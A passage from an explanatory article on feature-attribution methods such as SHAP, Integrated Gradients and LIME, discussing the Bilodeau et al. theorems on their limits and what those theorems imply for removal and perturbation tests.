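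Models that behave differently near the input can have the same score under completeness. Suppose a model has one feature $x$, and its output is 0 at the reference $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=1$. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, which is 1. But near the input, the model could follow $x$, which rises, or $2-x$, which falls, with a straight segment connecting either one to the reference. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the input can have any scores, because their outputs at the reference can differ.

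The theorem concerns the worst case, but errors can also be common. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models of the form $ax^n-x$, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time when $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution and the reference meets certain conditions.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how the output responded when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting this response in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on the three image datasets. The image results are poor evidence against LIME as people normally use it, because the researchers treated single pixels as features and fitted LIME to 100 noisy copies, far fewer than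 the 784 pixels in even an MNIST digit.

### What the theorems imply for removal tests

The theorems allow complete methods to pass removal tests. In the one-feature example, replacing the input with the reference lowers the output by 1, which matches the feature's score. With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a feature's score can still differ from the effect of removing it. For example, the two herons each get a Shapley value of ½, but hiding either one alone doesn't change the output.

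The guarantee no longer holds if the tester's replacement value differs from the method's reference. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.6, the method's reference is black (0), and the tester replaces the pixel with grey (0.5). The range from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't include the reference, so the theorem applies, and the score guarantees nothing about the effect of changing the pixel to grey. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect results to depend on whether the replacement matches the reference, but it doesn't show how much.

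The theorem applies directly to tests with small perturbations. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one feature. This is consistent with the plain gradient's lead over Integrated Gradients in several of those tests. The theorem can't predict the size of that lead, because it describes worst cases and trained networks are not worst cases.

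The theorems also don't undermine removal tests themselves, because these tests run the actual network on altered images. Their results don't depend on what some other network with the same attribution map would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach, in which the user decides what question needs answering and then queries the model repeatedly. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

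Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution method that meets two particular requirements doesn't let a user infer a model's behaviour in a chosen range without further assumptions. Summaries sometimes overstate this result. For example, Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, but scores for whole groups can work. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) found that common explanations become informative if the user can assume the model is simple or robust. It conjectures that only simple models have useful explanations of this kind for every input. BagNet-33's high score on single deletions fits that conjecture.
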